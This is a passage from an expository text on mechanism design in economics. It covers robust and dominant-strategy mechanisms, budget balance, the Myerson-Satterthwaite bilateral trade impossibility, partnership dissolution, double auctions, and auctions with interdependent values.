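The economist Robert Wilson argued that game theory would come closer to reality only through "repeated weakening of common knowledge assumptions". Common knowledge is what everyone knows, knows that everyone else knows, and so on. A book by Bergemann and Morris takes up Wilson's challenge. Hellwig traces demands for mechanisms that do not depend on beliefs back to Ledyard's *Incentive compatibility and incomplete information* (1978).

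Bergemann and Morris, in *Robust mechanism design* (2005), study mechanisms that must work whatever the participants believe, including what they believe about each other's beliefs. With private values and no restriction on transfers, this requirement amounts to making truthful reporting a dominant strategy. Truth must be best against every set of valuations the others could report, because a participant might be practically certain of any one of these sets.

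Bergemann and Morris show, however, that this equivalence can fail when the budget must balance. A designer who wants the transfers to add up to zero may not care who receives what, so the division of the money can vary with the participants' beliefs. Robustness to beliefs is then a weaker requirement than dominance.

Zhou (2025) gives a separate reason to prefer robust mechanisms, which applies when the designer does not know what participants believe about one another. For such a designer, dominant-strategy voting rules such as generalised majority voting are optimal for choosing between two options without transfers. Zhou also proves that robustly truthful mechanisms are optimal in settings with transfers.

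### How much does dominance cost?

Gershkov, Goeree and colleagues, in *On the Equivalence of Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation* (2013), prove that under certain conditions a designer loses nothing on average by insisting on dominant strategies. For any Bayesian truthful mechanism, there is a dominant-strategy mechanism that gives every participant the same average payoff at each possible valuation and the group the same expected total value. The result requires that

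- a single number describes each participant's private information, and the value of each option rises in a straight line with it
- these numbers are independent
- each participant's value depends only on their own number
- there are finitely many options

The two-person project satisfies these conditions. The equivalent mechanism is the pivotal mechanism with a fixed payment of 0.25 to each participant.

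| True values | Expected externality transfers | Sum | Pivotal transfers plus 0.25 each | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 0, 0 | 0 | +0.25, +0.25 | +0.5 |
| 2 and −1 | −0.5, +0.5 | 0 | −0.75, +0.25 | −0.5 |
| −1 and −1 | 0, 0 | 0 | +0.25, +0.25 | +0.5 |

In both mechanisms, a person with a value of 2 gets 1.75 on average and a person with a value of −1 gets −0.25. The transfers in the last column also average zero, because the middle row is twice as likely as each of the others. A designer who makes many such decisions, and can use the surplus from one to cover the deficit of another, therefore has little reason to rely on beliefs. But Gershkov and colleagues' theorem matches total transfers only on average, so it does not help a group that must balance its budget every time.

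Gershkov and colleagues' theorem also allows the equivalent dominant-strategy mechanism to make different decisions from the original. Consider a Bayesian truthful auction with two bidders, each equally likely to have a high or a low value. If the values match, each bidder gets the item with probability 1/2, and if they differ, each gets it with probability 1/4. Against a low rival, a bidder's chance falls from 1/2 to 1/4 when the bidder's own value rises, which is impossible in a dominant-strategy mechanism. The equivalent mechanism gives each bidder a chance of 3/8 in every case, the average chance in the original. In general, among all the rules with the right averages, they choose the one that minimises the average of the squared chances, weighted by how much each option matters to each participant. They prove that under this rule nobody's weighted chance falls when their own value rises.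 A designer who cares about the decision in each particular case may not accept the equivalent mechanism as a substitute.

Outside these conditions, requiring truthful reporting to be a dominant strategy can reduce even the seller's average revenue. In one of their examples, two bidders compete for two units and value the first and second unit differently, so a single number no longer describes each bidder. The best Bayesian mechanism earns the seller 4.24 on average, and the best dominant-strategy mechanism earns 4.22. This gap is small, but it can be much larger with correlated values because of bets like those of Crémer and McLean.

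### Balance without knowing the distribution

Hellwig studies an intermediate robustness requirement for a public good with a fixed cost. A shared shock determines the distribution from which everyone's value is drawn, and the designer doesn't know that distribution. Reporting truthfully must be each participant's best choice on average if the others are honest, whatever the distribution and the probability of each shock. Even so, with more than two participants, no mechanism that meets this requirement and treats everyone alike can always make the efficient decision and collect exactly the cost.

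The argument works for three neighbours who may each value a project costing 90 at 0, 15 or 80. Some of the possible distributions put nearly all the weight on 80 and others on 0, so that a participant is almost certain of the others' values. This near certainty fixes the payments one case at a time.

1. If two neighbours report 80, the project goes ahead whatever the third reports, so the third's payment cannot depend on the third's report. When all three report 80, each must pay 30. The third neighbour therefore also pays 30 after reporting 0.
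2. If two neighbours report 0, the project never goes ahead. By the same reasoning, the third pays nothing, even after reporting 80. Equal treatment and balance then mean that the other two pay nothing either.
3. If one neighbour reports 80, another reports 0 and the third reports 15, the project goes ahead, because 95 is more than 90. The third cannot pay more than 15, or a person with a value of 15 would report 0 and pay nothing. If the third reports 80 instead, the payment still cannot exceed 15, or a person with a value of 80 would report 15.
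4. Now suppose that the reports are 80, 80 and 0. By step 3, the first two pay at most 15 each, and by step 1 the last pays 30. The payments add up to at most 60, which does not cover the cost of 90.

Hellwig's full proof, which he calls "a monster", has to derive each of these steps from averages.

The theorem covers mechanisms that ask only for valuations. If the neighbours all know the distribution, the designer could ask them for that as well. For example, the designer could use the distribution C reports to calculate A's average pivotal payment, and give the money to B. C would neither gain nor lose by misreporting the distribution. Rotating the roles would balance the budget. This requires the neighbours to agree on the probabilities, which is the kind of assumption Wilson wanted to weaken.

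Hellwig also shows that as a group grows, the probability that the pivotal mechanism collects any surplus tends to zero, even with a shared shock. When the average value is zero, the surplus becomes rare but large, so the expected waste remains.

### Balance without truthful reports

Theodore Groves and John Ledyard proposed a different mechanism for public goods in 1977. Each participant reports an amount to add to or subtract from the quantity, rather than a full valuation, and the quantity is the sum of these requests. Everyone pays an equal share of the cost, plus a charge proportional to the square of the gap between their request and the average of the others' requests. They also receive a rebate that depends only on how widely the others' requests differ. With at least three participants, the designer can set the rebates so that the budget always balances.

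The price of one more unit is higher for people who request more than the average and lower for people who request less. These differences cancel out, so the prices add up to the cost of a unit. Once nobody wants to change their request, each person's value for one more unit equals their price, so the values also add up to the cost, as an efficient quantity requires. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet note that Groves and Ledyard did not need to assume quasilinear utility. But the result is a Nash equilibrium, so each person's best request depends on what the others request. Participants who do not know one another's values would have to find the equilibrium by trial and error, and could try to influence one another while doing so.

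## Will everyone take part willingly?

B ends up 20 worse off under the pivotal mechanism because the neighbours build the path. Whether B would rather stay out depends on whether the path would still be built without B's participation.

If the others decide without B, A and C build the path, B still pays a cost share, and B loses the same 20. So B has no reason to stay out, and neither does any other participant in a pivotal mechanism. Participant i's payoff is the greatest total for the whole group minus the others' best total. The greatest total is at least as large as the total from the decision the others would choose on their own, so i gets at least i's value for that decision. Pivotal payoffs are therefore never negative if nobody can be harmed by what the others would do without them. This condition holds for bidders who don't care which rival wins a painting, but not for B.

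Now suppose every neighbour has a veto, so if B stays out there is no path and B loses nothing. Bergemann, van Ryzin and Li (2026), in *Supply Chain Coordination Mechanism Design*, adapt the pivotal transfer to such cases. The designer still compares what the others get with the best they could do without i, but counts only the decisions available without i. With vetoes the only such decision is no path, so each neighbour's payoff is the whole gain of 20. This is the Groves mechanism with no extra term, and it costs the designer 40.

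### A buyer and a seller

An owner can normally veto a trade by refusing to sell. Suppose an item is worth 40 to its owner and 100 to a possible buyer, so a sale creates a gain of 60. The pivotal mechanism charges the buyer 40, which is what the seller gives up. It pays the seller 100, the value the buyer would not get without the seller. The buyer and seller each gain 60, and the designer loses 60, the whole gain from the trade. Vickrey's marketing agency ran a deficit for the same reason.

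If the seller had no right to the item, the designer could treat both people as bidders in a second-price auction. The buyer would pay 40 and there would be no deficit, but the seller would lose the item and receive nothing.

A designer could avoid the deficit by fixing a price of 50 in advance and letting the two trade if both agree. Neither could gain by lying, but a seller with a cost of 60 would refuse to sell to a buyer with a value of 100, even though the trade is worthwhile. If the price instead depends on the reports, each side has a reason to misreport to move it in their favour.

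Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no mechanism solves this problem. They assume that

- the seller's cost and the buyer's value are independent
- each could lie anywhere in some interval, with positive probability density throughout
- the two intervals overlap
- both traders have quasilinear utility and care only about their average gain

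In that case, no balanced, Bayesian truthful mechanism that both traders join willingly makes the trade exactly when the buyer values the item more than the seller does. "Willingly" here means only that each trader, knowing their own valuation but not the other's, does not expect to lose by taking part. They may still regret it afterwards.

### Why no mechanism works

Myerson and Satterthwaite derived their theorem by calculating what any truthful mechanism must pay the traders. Krishna and Perry's *Efficient Mechanism Design* (1998) gives a shorter proof based on payoff equivalence, and Williams's *A characterization of efficient, bayesian incentive compatible mechanisms* (1999) uses a closely related proof to extend the theorem to larger groups.

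1. By payoff equivalence, a trader's average payoff in any efficient, Bayesian truthful mechanism is the pivotal payoff plus a constant that doesn't depend on the trader's own valuation.
2. In the pivotal mechanism, a buyer with a value of 0 never buys and gains nothing. Likewise, a seller with a cost of 1 never sells and gains nothing.
3. If a mechanism is voluntary, these two must not lose by joining it, so neither constant can be negative. Every buyer and every seller therefore does at least as well on average as in the pivotal mechanism.
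4. All efficient mechanisms make the same trades and so create the same total gain. If the traders get at least as much of it as in the pivotal mechanism, the designer gets at most as much. The pivotal mechanism thus raises the most money.
5. The pivotal mechanism loses the difference between value and cost on every trade and never makes a profit. It runs a deficit on average, so every alternative does too, and none can balance.

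Step 2 relies on the overlap between the intervals. If the seller's cost were never above 50 and the buyer's value never below 60, every buyer and seller would trade, and a fixed price of 55 would always work. The impossibility also depends on the intervals having no gaps. In an example by Myerson and Satterthwaite, the seller's cost is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 is then efficient, because the only worthwhile trade is between a cost of 1 and a value of 3. If the density is positive across the whole of both intervals, however small it is, the impossibility holds again.

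Krishna and Perry's result applies beyond trade to any group with independent private valuations and convex domains, and each person's payoff from staying out may depend on their own valuation. For each participant, the designer finds the valuation at which joining brings the smallest gain. The weakest-type mechanism leaves a participant with that valuation indifferent between joining and staying out, and it raises the most money among all efficient, Bayesian truthful, voluntary mechanisms. A mechanism with these three properties can also balance its budget exactly when the weakest-type mechanism makes no loss on average. The designer can then build one by adding fixed side payments to the expected externality mechanism, which already balances, so that everyone is willing to join.

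When a company divides a scarce resource among its divisions, no division owns anything beforehand and none can be harmed, so the weakest-type mechanism never makes a loss. A public project is harder to finance. Suppose neighbours who stay out owe nothing, not even a cost share. A then pays 60 for the path, as in Clarke's scheme, but B and C pay nothing, because the path would be worth building even if either one's value were left out. The payments fall 30 short of the cost of 90. Krishna and Perry prove that if each person's value could be anything from zero to some maximum, no efficient mechanism that people join willingly can always cover the cost.

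### Who could pay the deficit?

The pivotal mechanism's deficit on a trade is the distance from the seller's cost to the buyer's value. A price t lies between them with probability F_S(t)(1 − F_B(t)), where F_S(t) is the chance that the cost is below t and F_B(t) the chance that the value is. If the two intervals are the same, the average deficit is therefore

∫ F_S(t)(1 − F_B(t)) dt

Myerson and Satterthwaite show that this is the smallest outside subsidy that makes efficient trade possible. If the intervals differ, the integral runs only over their overlap. For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the subsidy is ∫ t(1 − t) dt = 1/6, which equals the average gain from trade.

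The traders could try to fund the pivotal mechanism themselves with an entry fee of 1/12 each. A buyer with value v expects to gain v²/2 from the mechanism, so anyone with a value below about 0.41 would refuse to pay. But if the two signed the contract before learning their valuations, each would expect to gain 1/6, which is more than the fee, so both would sign. Two firms that expect to trade for years may be able to do this, but strangers haggling over a used car cannot, because they already know what it is worth to them.

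One of the traders could also cover the deficit. Bergemann and colleagues study a retailer that runs a pivotal mechanism to agree delivery plans with a supplier. If the two firms don't agree, they go back to their usual just-in-time orders. The retailer pays the supplier the retailer's own gain from the new plan, so the supplier gets the entire joint gain and the retailer is no better off. In the earlier example, a buyer who ran the mechanism would pay 100 for an item worth 100.

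Bergemann and colleagues suggest a fixed activity fee to give the retailer a share. The fee doesn't distort the choice of plan, but a supplier who expects to gain less than the fee won't take part. With a fee of 25, the buyer in the example in effect makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer of 75, and loses the trade if the seller's cost is 80.

### The best that balanced trade can do

Without a subsidy, some worthwhile trades must fail. Suppose the buyer's value and the seller's cost are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that in any balanced, voluntary mechanism, the value must exceed the cost by at least 1/2 on average when the two trade. If they traded whenever the value was higher, the average difference would be only 1/3, so the designer has to give up the trades that create the least gain. The best mechanism makes a trade only if the difference d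 is at least 1/4, which raises the average to 1/2. Its expected gain is ∫ d(1 − d) dd from 1/4 to 1, or 9/64, which is about 84% of the 1/6 that efficient trade would give.

Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson studied an ordinary bargaining game that achieves this result. The buyer and seller name prices at the same time and trade at the average if the buyer's price is higher. In one equilibrium, a seller with cost c asks for 2c/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value v offers 2v/3 + 1/12. A seller with a cost of 0.4 asks for 0.52. A buyer with a value of 1 offers 0.75, and they trade at about 0.63. A buyer with a value of 0.6 offers only 0.48, so they don't trade, although both would gain from trading at 0.5. By the revelation principle, no other voluntary bargaining procedure could do better on average.

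A profit-seeking broker would restrict trade further. Myerson and Satterthwaite find that the broker's best plan is to allow trade only when the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by at least 1/2. The total gain then falls to 1/12, and the broker keeps half of it.

Liu, Qin, Ren and Wang showed in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (2026) that the best balanced mechanism always achieves at least half of the efficient gains, whatever the distributions of the two traders' values, and that for some distributions it achieves no more than half. Earlier work had only placed this worst case between 32% and 74%. *Second-Best Gains from Trade in Matching Markets* (2026) finds the same worst case of one half in markets with many buyers and sellers.

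The designer must know both distributions to find the best mechanism. A simpler procedure, which doesn't require the designer to know either distribution, is to toss a coin to decide which trader makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The trader who makes the offer still has to guess the other's valuation. With evenly spread valuations, the expected gain is 1/8, or 75% of the efficient gain.

Hartline and Wang show in *A Geometric Analysis of Gains from Trade* (2025) that the coin toss always achieves at least a quarter of the efficient gains. For a buyer with value v, let m(v) be the median cost among sellers whose cost is below v. This median splits the possible gain into the parts above and below it.

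1. The part above is at most v − m(v), and it is available whenever the seller's cost is below v. A buyer who offers m(v) gains v − m(v) in half of these cases. The best offer must do at least as well, so the buyer gets at least half of the upper part on average.
2. A seller with cost c can ask for the price p at which c = m(p), so that twice as many sellers have costs below p as below c. With costs spread evenly from 0, a seller with a cost of 0.2 would ask for 0.4. A buyer with value v accepts such a price from exactly those sellers whose cost is below m(v), the cheaper half of the sellers with costs below v. The prices these sellers ask are spread in the same way as all the costs below v. The upper half of those costs are all at least m(v), so the average price is at least halfway from the cheaper half's average cost to m(v). These prices therefore give sellers at least half of the lower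 part on average, and the sellers' best offers must do at least as well.
3. Each trader makes the offer half the time, so together they get at least a quarter of the efficient gain.

The true guarantee is higher. According to *An Improved Upper Bound for the Random-Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* (2026), a result by Bei, Wu and Zhou implies that it is at least 1/e, or 37%. Jo found distributions for which the coin toss achieves only 46%, so the guarantee can be no higher than that. The exact worst case is still unknown.

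A fixed price can also work well, and it makes truthful reporting a dominant strategy. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that a fixed price loses at most half of the efficient gains from trade when the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

### Dividing the ownership

The designer may be able to start from a different pattern of ownership instead of giving up trades. Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987), in *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, study jointly owned items, such as a house that siblings have inherited. One of them should end up with the whole house and pay the others. A partner who stays out keeps their share r, which is worth r times their value for the whole.

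Sole owners can only sell, so they always gain by exaggerating what the item is worth to them. A half-owner doesn't know whether they will end up buying or selling, and exaggerating may lead them to buy at too high a price. Half-owners therefore need less money to report honestly. The partner most reluctant to take part is the one who will, on average, end up with the share they started with.

Suppose two partners have values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The simplest Groves mechanism gives each a payoff equal to the higher of the two values, and costs the designer 2/3 on average. To recover this, the designer can charge fixed entry fees. A partner with share r and value v expects a payoff of (1 + v²)/2 from joining, before the fee, and rv from staying out. The difference is smallest when v = r, so the partner will join at any fee up to (1 − r²)/2, whatever their value.

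| Shares | Highest fee for partner 1 | Highest fee for partner 2 | Total (0.667 needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| 75%, 25% | 0.219 | 0.469 | 0.688 |
| 90%, 10% | 0.095 | 0.495 | 0.59 |
| 100%, 0% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last row is the case of an ordinary seller and buyer, and its shortfall of 1/6 is the subsidy from before. Efficient dissolution is possible as long as neither partner owns more than about 79%. Cramton and colleagues prove that, for any common distribution of values and any number of partners, efficient dissolution is possible with equal shares and impossible with a single owner.

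With equal shares, a simple auction is enough. The higher bidder takes the item and pays the other partner half of the winning bid. In equilibrium, each partner bids two thirds of their value. If a house is worth 90 to one sibling and 45 to the other, they bid 60 and 30, and the first takes the house and pays 30. Both do better than with half a house. If the values were 80 and 75, the loser would get about 27 for a half-share worth 37.5, so the auction is voluntary only in that nobody expects to lose on average. It ignores the actual shares and fails if one partner owns more than 57.7%. Cramton and colleagues also give a bidding game with advance side payments that succeeds whenever any mechanism can, but the designer needs to know the distribution of values to calculate the payments.

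The work of Cramton and colleagues began with a plan by the US Federal Communications Commission to hand out cellular telephone licences by lottery. The winner of a licence is its sole owner, and resale can't be relied on to move the licence to the applicant who values it most. Before the lottery, each of n applicants in effect owns 1/n of the licence. Cramton and colleagues suggest that the applicants join together, so that they are certain to win the lottery, and then run the bidding game among themselves.

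### Many traders

Competition reduces the deficit even if one person owns the item. If a second buyer values the item at 90, the first buyer has to pay 90 instead of 40, and the pivotal mechanism's deficit falls from 60 to 10. Garratt and Pycia note in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that efficient trade with several buyers is possible without a subsidy for some distributions of valuations that differ between traders.

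With many sellers as well, a designer can keep truthful reporting as a dominant strategy and give up very little. The rule in McAfee's *A dominant strategy double auction* (1992) sacrifices at most one trade, the least valuable of the worthwhile ones. *SBBA* (Segal-Halevi, Hassidim and Aumann, 2016) describes this rule for traders who each want to buy or sell one unit. The designer ranks buyers from the highest value down and sellers from the lowest cost up, and counts the k pairs in which the buyer's value is at least the seller's cost. The candidate price is halfway between the reports of the next buyer and seller in line, who should not trade.

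- If this price is acceptable to the kth buyer and the kth seller, all k pairs trade at it.
- Otherwise, or if there is no next buyer or seller, only the first k − 1 pairs trade. The buyers pay the kth buyer's value, the sellers receive the kth seller's cost, and the designer keeps the difference.

For example, suppose buyers value a unit at 10, 9, 7 and 5, and sellers have costs of 2, 3, 4 and 6. Three trades are worthwhile. The price is 5.5, the average of the fourth buyer's value and the fourth seller's cost, and all three pairs trade at it. The pivotal mechanism would charge these buyers 5 each and pay the sellers 6 each, leaving a deficit of 3.

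If the fourth seller's cost were 10, the suggested price would be 7.5, which is too high for the third buyer. The first two buyers would then pay 7 each and the first two sellers would receive 4 each. The third buyer could get a unit at 7.5 by reporting 9.5, but the unit is worth only 7 to that buyer. Those who trade can't improve their price, because it depends only on reports by people who don't trade.

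The lost trade is the least valuable of the k, so the loss is at most 1/k of the gains. In this example the loss is 3 out of 17. The designer keeps 6 of the remaining 14, and the traders get 8. Segal-Halevi and colleagues show that in extreme cases the designer can end up with nearly all the gains, and point out that traders who notice this may move to another market.

In their own version, the price is the lower of the kth buyer's value and the next seller's cost, and every payment goes directly from a buyer to a seller. If the kth buyer's value is lower, that buyer drops out and a lottery excludes one of the k sellers. The designer can't exclude the seller with the highest cost instead, because that seller would then report a lower cost to get in. In the example, two buyers pay 7 each to two sellers chosen at random from three, and the traders gain 13 on average instead of 8. The loss is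 still at most 1/k, but only on average.

The problem can become minor even in a small market. Cramton and colleagues cite a calculation by Thomas Gresik and Mark Satterthwaite for evenly spread values, in which six buyers and six sellers of single units can achieve 99.31% of the efficient gains.

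## What if values depend on other people's information or change over time?

Economists call values interdependent when what a decision is worth to one participant depends on what another participant knows. Suppose several firms want to drill for oil on the same land, and only one has surveyed it. From the survey, that firm learns what the land is worth to itself and much about what it is worth to its rivals. The mechanisms so far assume private values, which rules out such cases.

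Each participant i has private information, or a signal, s_i, and a valuation v_i(d; s_1, ..., s_n) that now depends on everybody's signals. Participants don't know their own valuations, so they report their signals instead, and the designer calculates all the valuations from the reports.

### Where the Groves proof breaks

Suppose two bidders want an oil field and only bidder 1 has a signal, s. The field is worth v_1 = s to bidder 1 and v_2 = 2s − 4 to bidder 2, who has higher fixed costs but earns more on each barrel. Bidder 1 should win at s = 3, where the values are 3 and 2, but bidder 2 should win at s = 5, where they are 5 and 6.

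As in the case where only A knows whether the path will flood, bidder 1's report affects the transfer through both the decision and the estimate of the other bidder's value. Under the simplest Groves mechanism, an honest bidder 1 with s = 3 wins the field and gets 3. Reporting 5 would lose the field but bring a transfer of 6, and reporting 100 would bring 196. The pivotal mechanism also rewards misreporting. At s = 5, an honest bidder 1 would lose the field, but by reporting 3 could win it and pay 2 for a field worth 5.

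No other transfers would help. Let t_W be bidder 1's transfer after reporting 3 and winning, and t_L the transfer after reporting 5 and losing. Honesty is best in both cases only if

- at s = 3: 3 + t_W ≥ t_L
- at s = 5: t_L ≥ 5 + t_W

The difference t_L − t_W would have to be both at most 3 and at least 5, which is impossible. Winning is worth more to bidder 1 when there is more oil, so any compensation that is enough for bidder 1 to give up the field at s = 5 would also be enough at s = 3.

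### Single crossing

Dasgupta and Maskin (2000), in *Efficient Auctions*, use a similar example with two oil drillers and identify the condition that it violates. Whenever bidders i and j are tied for the highest value, i's signal must affect i's own value more than it affects j's:

∂v_i/∂s_i > ∂v_j/∂s_i

This is a single-crossing condition. As s_i rises, i's value can overtake j's but cannot fall behind it, so a higher s_i never makes i lose the item. In the oil example, a one-unit increase in s raises bidder 1's value by 1 and bidder 2's by 2.

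Private values always satisfy the condition because the right-hand side is zero. The condition also holds if each bidder's value has a part shared by all bidders and a personal part, and each bidder has a noisy estimate of their own value. The estimate is informative about both parts of the bidder's own value, but only about the shared part of a rival's.

Dasgupta and Maskin show that if single crossing fails, there are independent signals for which no auction is efficient. With correlated signals, the designer could still use bets like those of Crémer and McLean. Otherwise the designer has to accept a worse decision. In the example, always giving the field to bidder 2 yields a value of 2 out of a possible 3 when s = 3, and the full 6 when s = 5. *Interdependent Values without Single-Crossing* (2018) looks for truthful auctions that guarantee some share of the best total value in such cases,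 without assuming anything about how likely the signals are.

### The generalised Vickrey auction

Now suppose that both bidders have a signal between 0 and 100, with

v_1 = s_1 + s_2/2 and v_2 = s_2 + s_1/2

Single crossing holds because each signal counts twice as much for its owner as for the other bidder. If bidder 1's signal is 60 and bidder 2's is 40, the field is worth 80 to bidder 1 and 70 to bidder 2, so bidder 1 should win.

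If bidder 1 had to pay bidder 2's estimated value, the price would be 70, but bidder 1 could cut it to 60.5 by reporting 41. The auctioneer can prevent this by calculating the price from the lowest report that would still have won for bidder 1. That report is 40, at which the field would be worth 60 to each bidder, so bidder 1 pays 60 after any winning report. In general, bidder 1 gains s_1 − s_2 by winning, which is positive exactly when bidder 1 should win.

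This version requires the auctioneer to know both formulas and what kind of information each bidder has. Dasgupta and Maskin consider that unrealistic and let the bidders express the connection themselves. Each submits a schedule of contingent bids, which gives the bidder's own value for each value that the rival might turn out to have. Here the honest schedules are

- bidder 1: 45 + v_2/2
- bidder 2: 30 + v_1/2

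The auctioneer finds the pair of values that fits both schedules, 80 and 70, and the bidder with the higher value wins. The winner pays the price p for which the loser's schedule gives the loser a value of p when the winner's value is also p. For bidder 1, p = 30 + p/2, so the price is again 60. Bidder 1's own schedule doesn't affect this price.

Bidders who don't know how their values are connected can submit a single number, as in an ordinary second-price auction, and get much the same result as they would there. With only two bidders, the ordinary auction is in fact efficient too. But suppose three bidders have the values

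- v_1 = s_1 + s_2/2 + s_3/4
- v_2 = s_2 + s_1/4 + s_3/2
- v_3 = s_3

If s_1 and s_2 are both 1, bidder 1 should win when s_3 is slightly below 1, and bidder 2 should win when it is slightly above 1. Only bidder 3 knows s_3, so bidders 1 and 2 can't take account of it in an ordinary auction, but they can with contingent bids. Dasgupta and Maskin extend their auction to any number of bidders and goods, as long as a single number describes each bidder's information.

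### What ex post truthfulness guarantees

The generalised auction is ex post truthful. For all signals s and every alternative report r_i,

v_i(d(s); s) + t_i(s) ≥ v_i(d(r_i, s_−i); s) + t_i(r_i, s_−i)

If the other bidders report honestly, a bidder who later learns everyone's signals will not regret having done the same. The auction works the same way whatever the distribution of signals, so neither the bidders nor the auctioneer needs to know it.

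The guarantee doesn't cover lies by others. Suppose bidder 2 has a signal of 0 but reports 50. Bidder 1 honestly reports a signal of 60, wins, and pays 75 for a field worth 60. With private values, another bidder's lie could change the price but not the item's value to the winner, so an honest winner never overpaid. With interdependent values, Williams and Radner showed in 1988 that in general no efficient mechanism makes truth a dominant strategy.

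Honest reporting is also not the only equilibrium. If bidder 2 always reports 100 and bidder 1 always reports 0, bidder 2 gets the field for free. Bidder 1 could do no better, since matching the report of 100 would mean paying 150, the most the field could be worth. In *Efficient and Dominance Solvable Auctions with Interdependent Valuations*, Chung and Ely (2019) show that most equilibria of this kind are inefficient, and ask when bidders could rule them out by reasoning about one another.

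In the two-bidder example, the bidders can work out that they should report truthfully by repeatedly ruling out bad reports. Suppose bidder 1 knows that bidder 2's report is within δ of the truth. If bidder 2 reports r, bidder 1's price is 1.5r, and the gain from winning is within δ/2 of s_1 − r. Bidder 1 therefore wants to win whenever r is below s_1 − δ/2 and to lose whenever r is above s_1 + δ/2, which rules out any report more than δ/2 from the truth. The same reasoning applies to bidder 2, so the largest sensible lie falls from 100 to 50, then to 25, and so on toward zero.

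Chung and Ely prove that with two bidders, single crossing is enough to ensure that ruling out strategies leaves only honest reporting. With more bidders, in a model where all bidders have the same linear formula, each bidder's own signal must matter more to them than all the others' signals combined. If a third bidder joined and every rival's signal still had a weight of one half, the rivals' weights would add up to 1, and honest reporting would no longer be the only strategy left. Some other kind of auction might still work, because the revelation principle doesn't hold for this way of ruling out strategies.

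### When information has several parts

A driller may know something about both its own equipment and the oil. Suppose the field is worth x_i + c_1 + c_2 to driller i, where x_i is the amount i's equipment saves and c_i is i's information about the oil. The oil is worth the same to both drillers, so the one with the better equipment should win.

If x_2 is 20, driller 1 should win with x_1 = 30 and c_1 = 10 but lose with x_1 = 10 and c_1 = 30. Winning is worth 40 + c_2 to driller 1 in both cases, so it will be honest in both only if the transfers make it indifferent between winning and losing. But then a driller with x_1 = 11 and c_1 = 30, which should also lose, would strictly prefer to win and would report x_1 = 30 and c_1 = 10. Bikhchandani explains that this problem arises because one number can't summarise what a bidder knows when its rivals care only about the part that concerns the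 common value.

Eric Maskin described a problem of this kind in 1992. In *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations*, Jehiel and Moldovanu (1999) prove that efficiency is impossible whenever a participant has information that matters for the efficient decision but not for that participant's own value, even if its effect on the others is tiny. Their main theorem covers a less obvious case, in which all of a participant's information affects that participant's own value, but in different proportions from its effect on the group's value.

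For example, firm 1 may have two signals, s_A and s_B, about two possible sites for a joint project. Each unit of s_A makes site A worth 1 more to both firms, and each unit of s_B makes site B worth 1 more to firm 1 only. Firm 1's preference between the sites depends on s_A − s_B, but which site has the higher total value depends on 2s_A − s_B. If firm 2's information adds 7 more to the total value of B than to that of A, the firms should choose A when firm 1's signals are 10 and 10, and B when they are 4 and 4. Firm 1's preference is the same in both cases, so no transfer can make it prefer A in the first and B in the second.

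Jehiel and Moldovanu call the missing condition congruence, which requires the ratio between two signals' effects on the participant's own value to equal the ratio between their effects on the total. In this example the ratios are 1:1 and 2:1. Because the condition is an exact equality, almost any small change to the valuations violates it. Private values always satisfy it, and so do symmetric cases in which each signal affects everybody equally.

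The theorem is stronger than the failure of dominance because it also rules out mechanisms in which honesty is best only on average, whatever transfers they use, including ones that need outside money. But it assumes independent signals, and Jehiel and Moldovanu suspect that correlation would make efficiency possible in some cases, though perhaps only with unlimited transfers. If a single number describes each participant's information, efficiency requires only that i's signal rank the decisions in the same order for i as for the group, which is true of many valuations.

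Dropping the requirement of efficiency doesn't help much if the mechanism has to be ex post truthful. Jehiel, Meyer‐ter‐Vehn and colleagues (2006), in *The Limits of ex post Implementation*, prove that for generic valuations and signals with several parts, every deterministic rule that is ex post truthful always chooses the same decision. The theorem may fail for non-generic valuations, some of which are common. For example, if losing bidders don't care whether a rival gets an item, the designer can offer it to bidder 1 at a fixed price and leave it unsold if the reports put its value to bidder 1 below that price. The decision then depends on the reports, but the other bidders gain nothing by lying about their signals.

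A designer can also use a weaker standard. *Posterior Implementation versus Ex-Post Implementation* (Jehiel, Meyer-Ter-Vehn and colleagues, 2007) requires each participant's strategy to be best given what the mechanism reveals, rather than given everything the others know, and includes an example in which this succeeds. Dasgupta and Maskin instead look for the most efficient auction among those that bidders have no reason to manipulate. For a single item, their auction achieves this in a broad class of cases by treating x_1 + c_1 as one signal. Jehiel and Moldovanu point out that the designer can't generally simplify signals in this way when a participant cares about more than two outcomes, as in most sales of several different items.

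### Setting the transfers afterwards

The impossibility results assume that the designer must fix the transfers before anyone learns what the decision was really worth. *Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Mezzetti, 2004) drops this assumption and shows that a two-stage mechanism can then achieve efficiency.

1. Participants report their signals, and the designer makes the decision that is efficient according to the reports.
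2. Participants see what the decision is worth to them and report that amount. Each then receives the total that the others report, plus a term that the participant's own reports cannot affect.

In the oil example, suppose that s = 3 and bidder 1 falsely reports 5. Bidder 2 gets the field, finds that it is worth 2, and reports 2. Bidder 1 therefore receives 2, whereas the simplest Groves mechanism would have paid 6. By reporting honestly, bidder 1 would have won a field worth 3. If s = 5, bidder 1 receives a transfer of 6 by reporting honestly, but would win a field worth only 5 by reporting 3. A false signal can no longer inflate the others' values, so it affects the transfer only through the decision, as in the original proof. The argument holds without single crossing and for signals with any number of parts.

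The second stage is the weak point, because bidder 2's report of what the field turned out to be worth determines bidder 1's transfer but not bidder 2's own. Bidder 2 therefore neither gains nor loses by telling the truth. A bidder 2 who disliked bidder 1 could report zero, and one who expected a share of the money could report a million. When reporting the signal, bidder 1 has to trust bidder 2 not to do either.

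The designer must also wait until the results are known, which could take decades for an oil field. If bidder 2 sells the field or goes bankrupt before then, there may be nobody who can report its value.

Kunimoto and Zhang (2019) study Mezzetti's approach for a buyer and a seller who have different information about the same good. They describe a generalised version that always makes the efficient decision and balances the budget, and in which honest reporting in both stages is an equilibrium given the traders' beliefs. *Dynamic Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations* (2015) applies the two-stage idea to recurring decisions.

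### Private values that change over time

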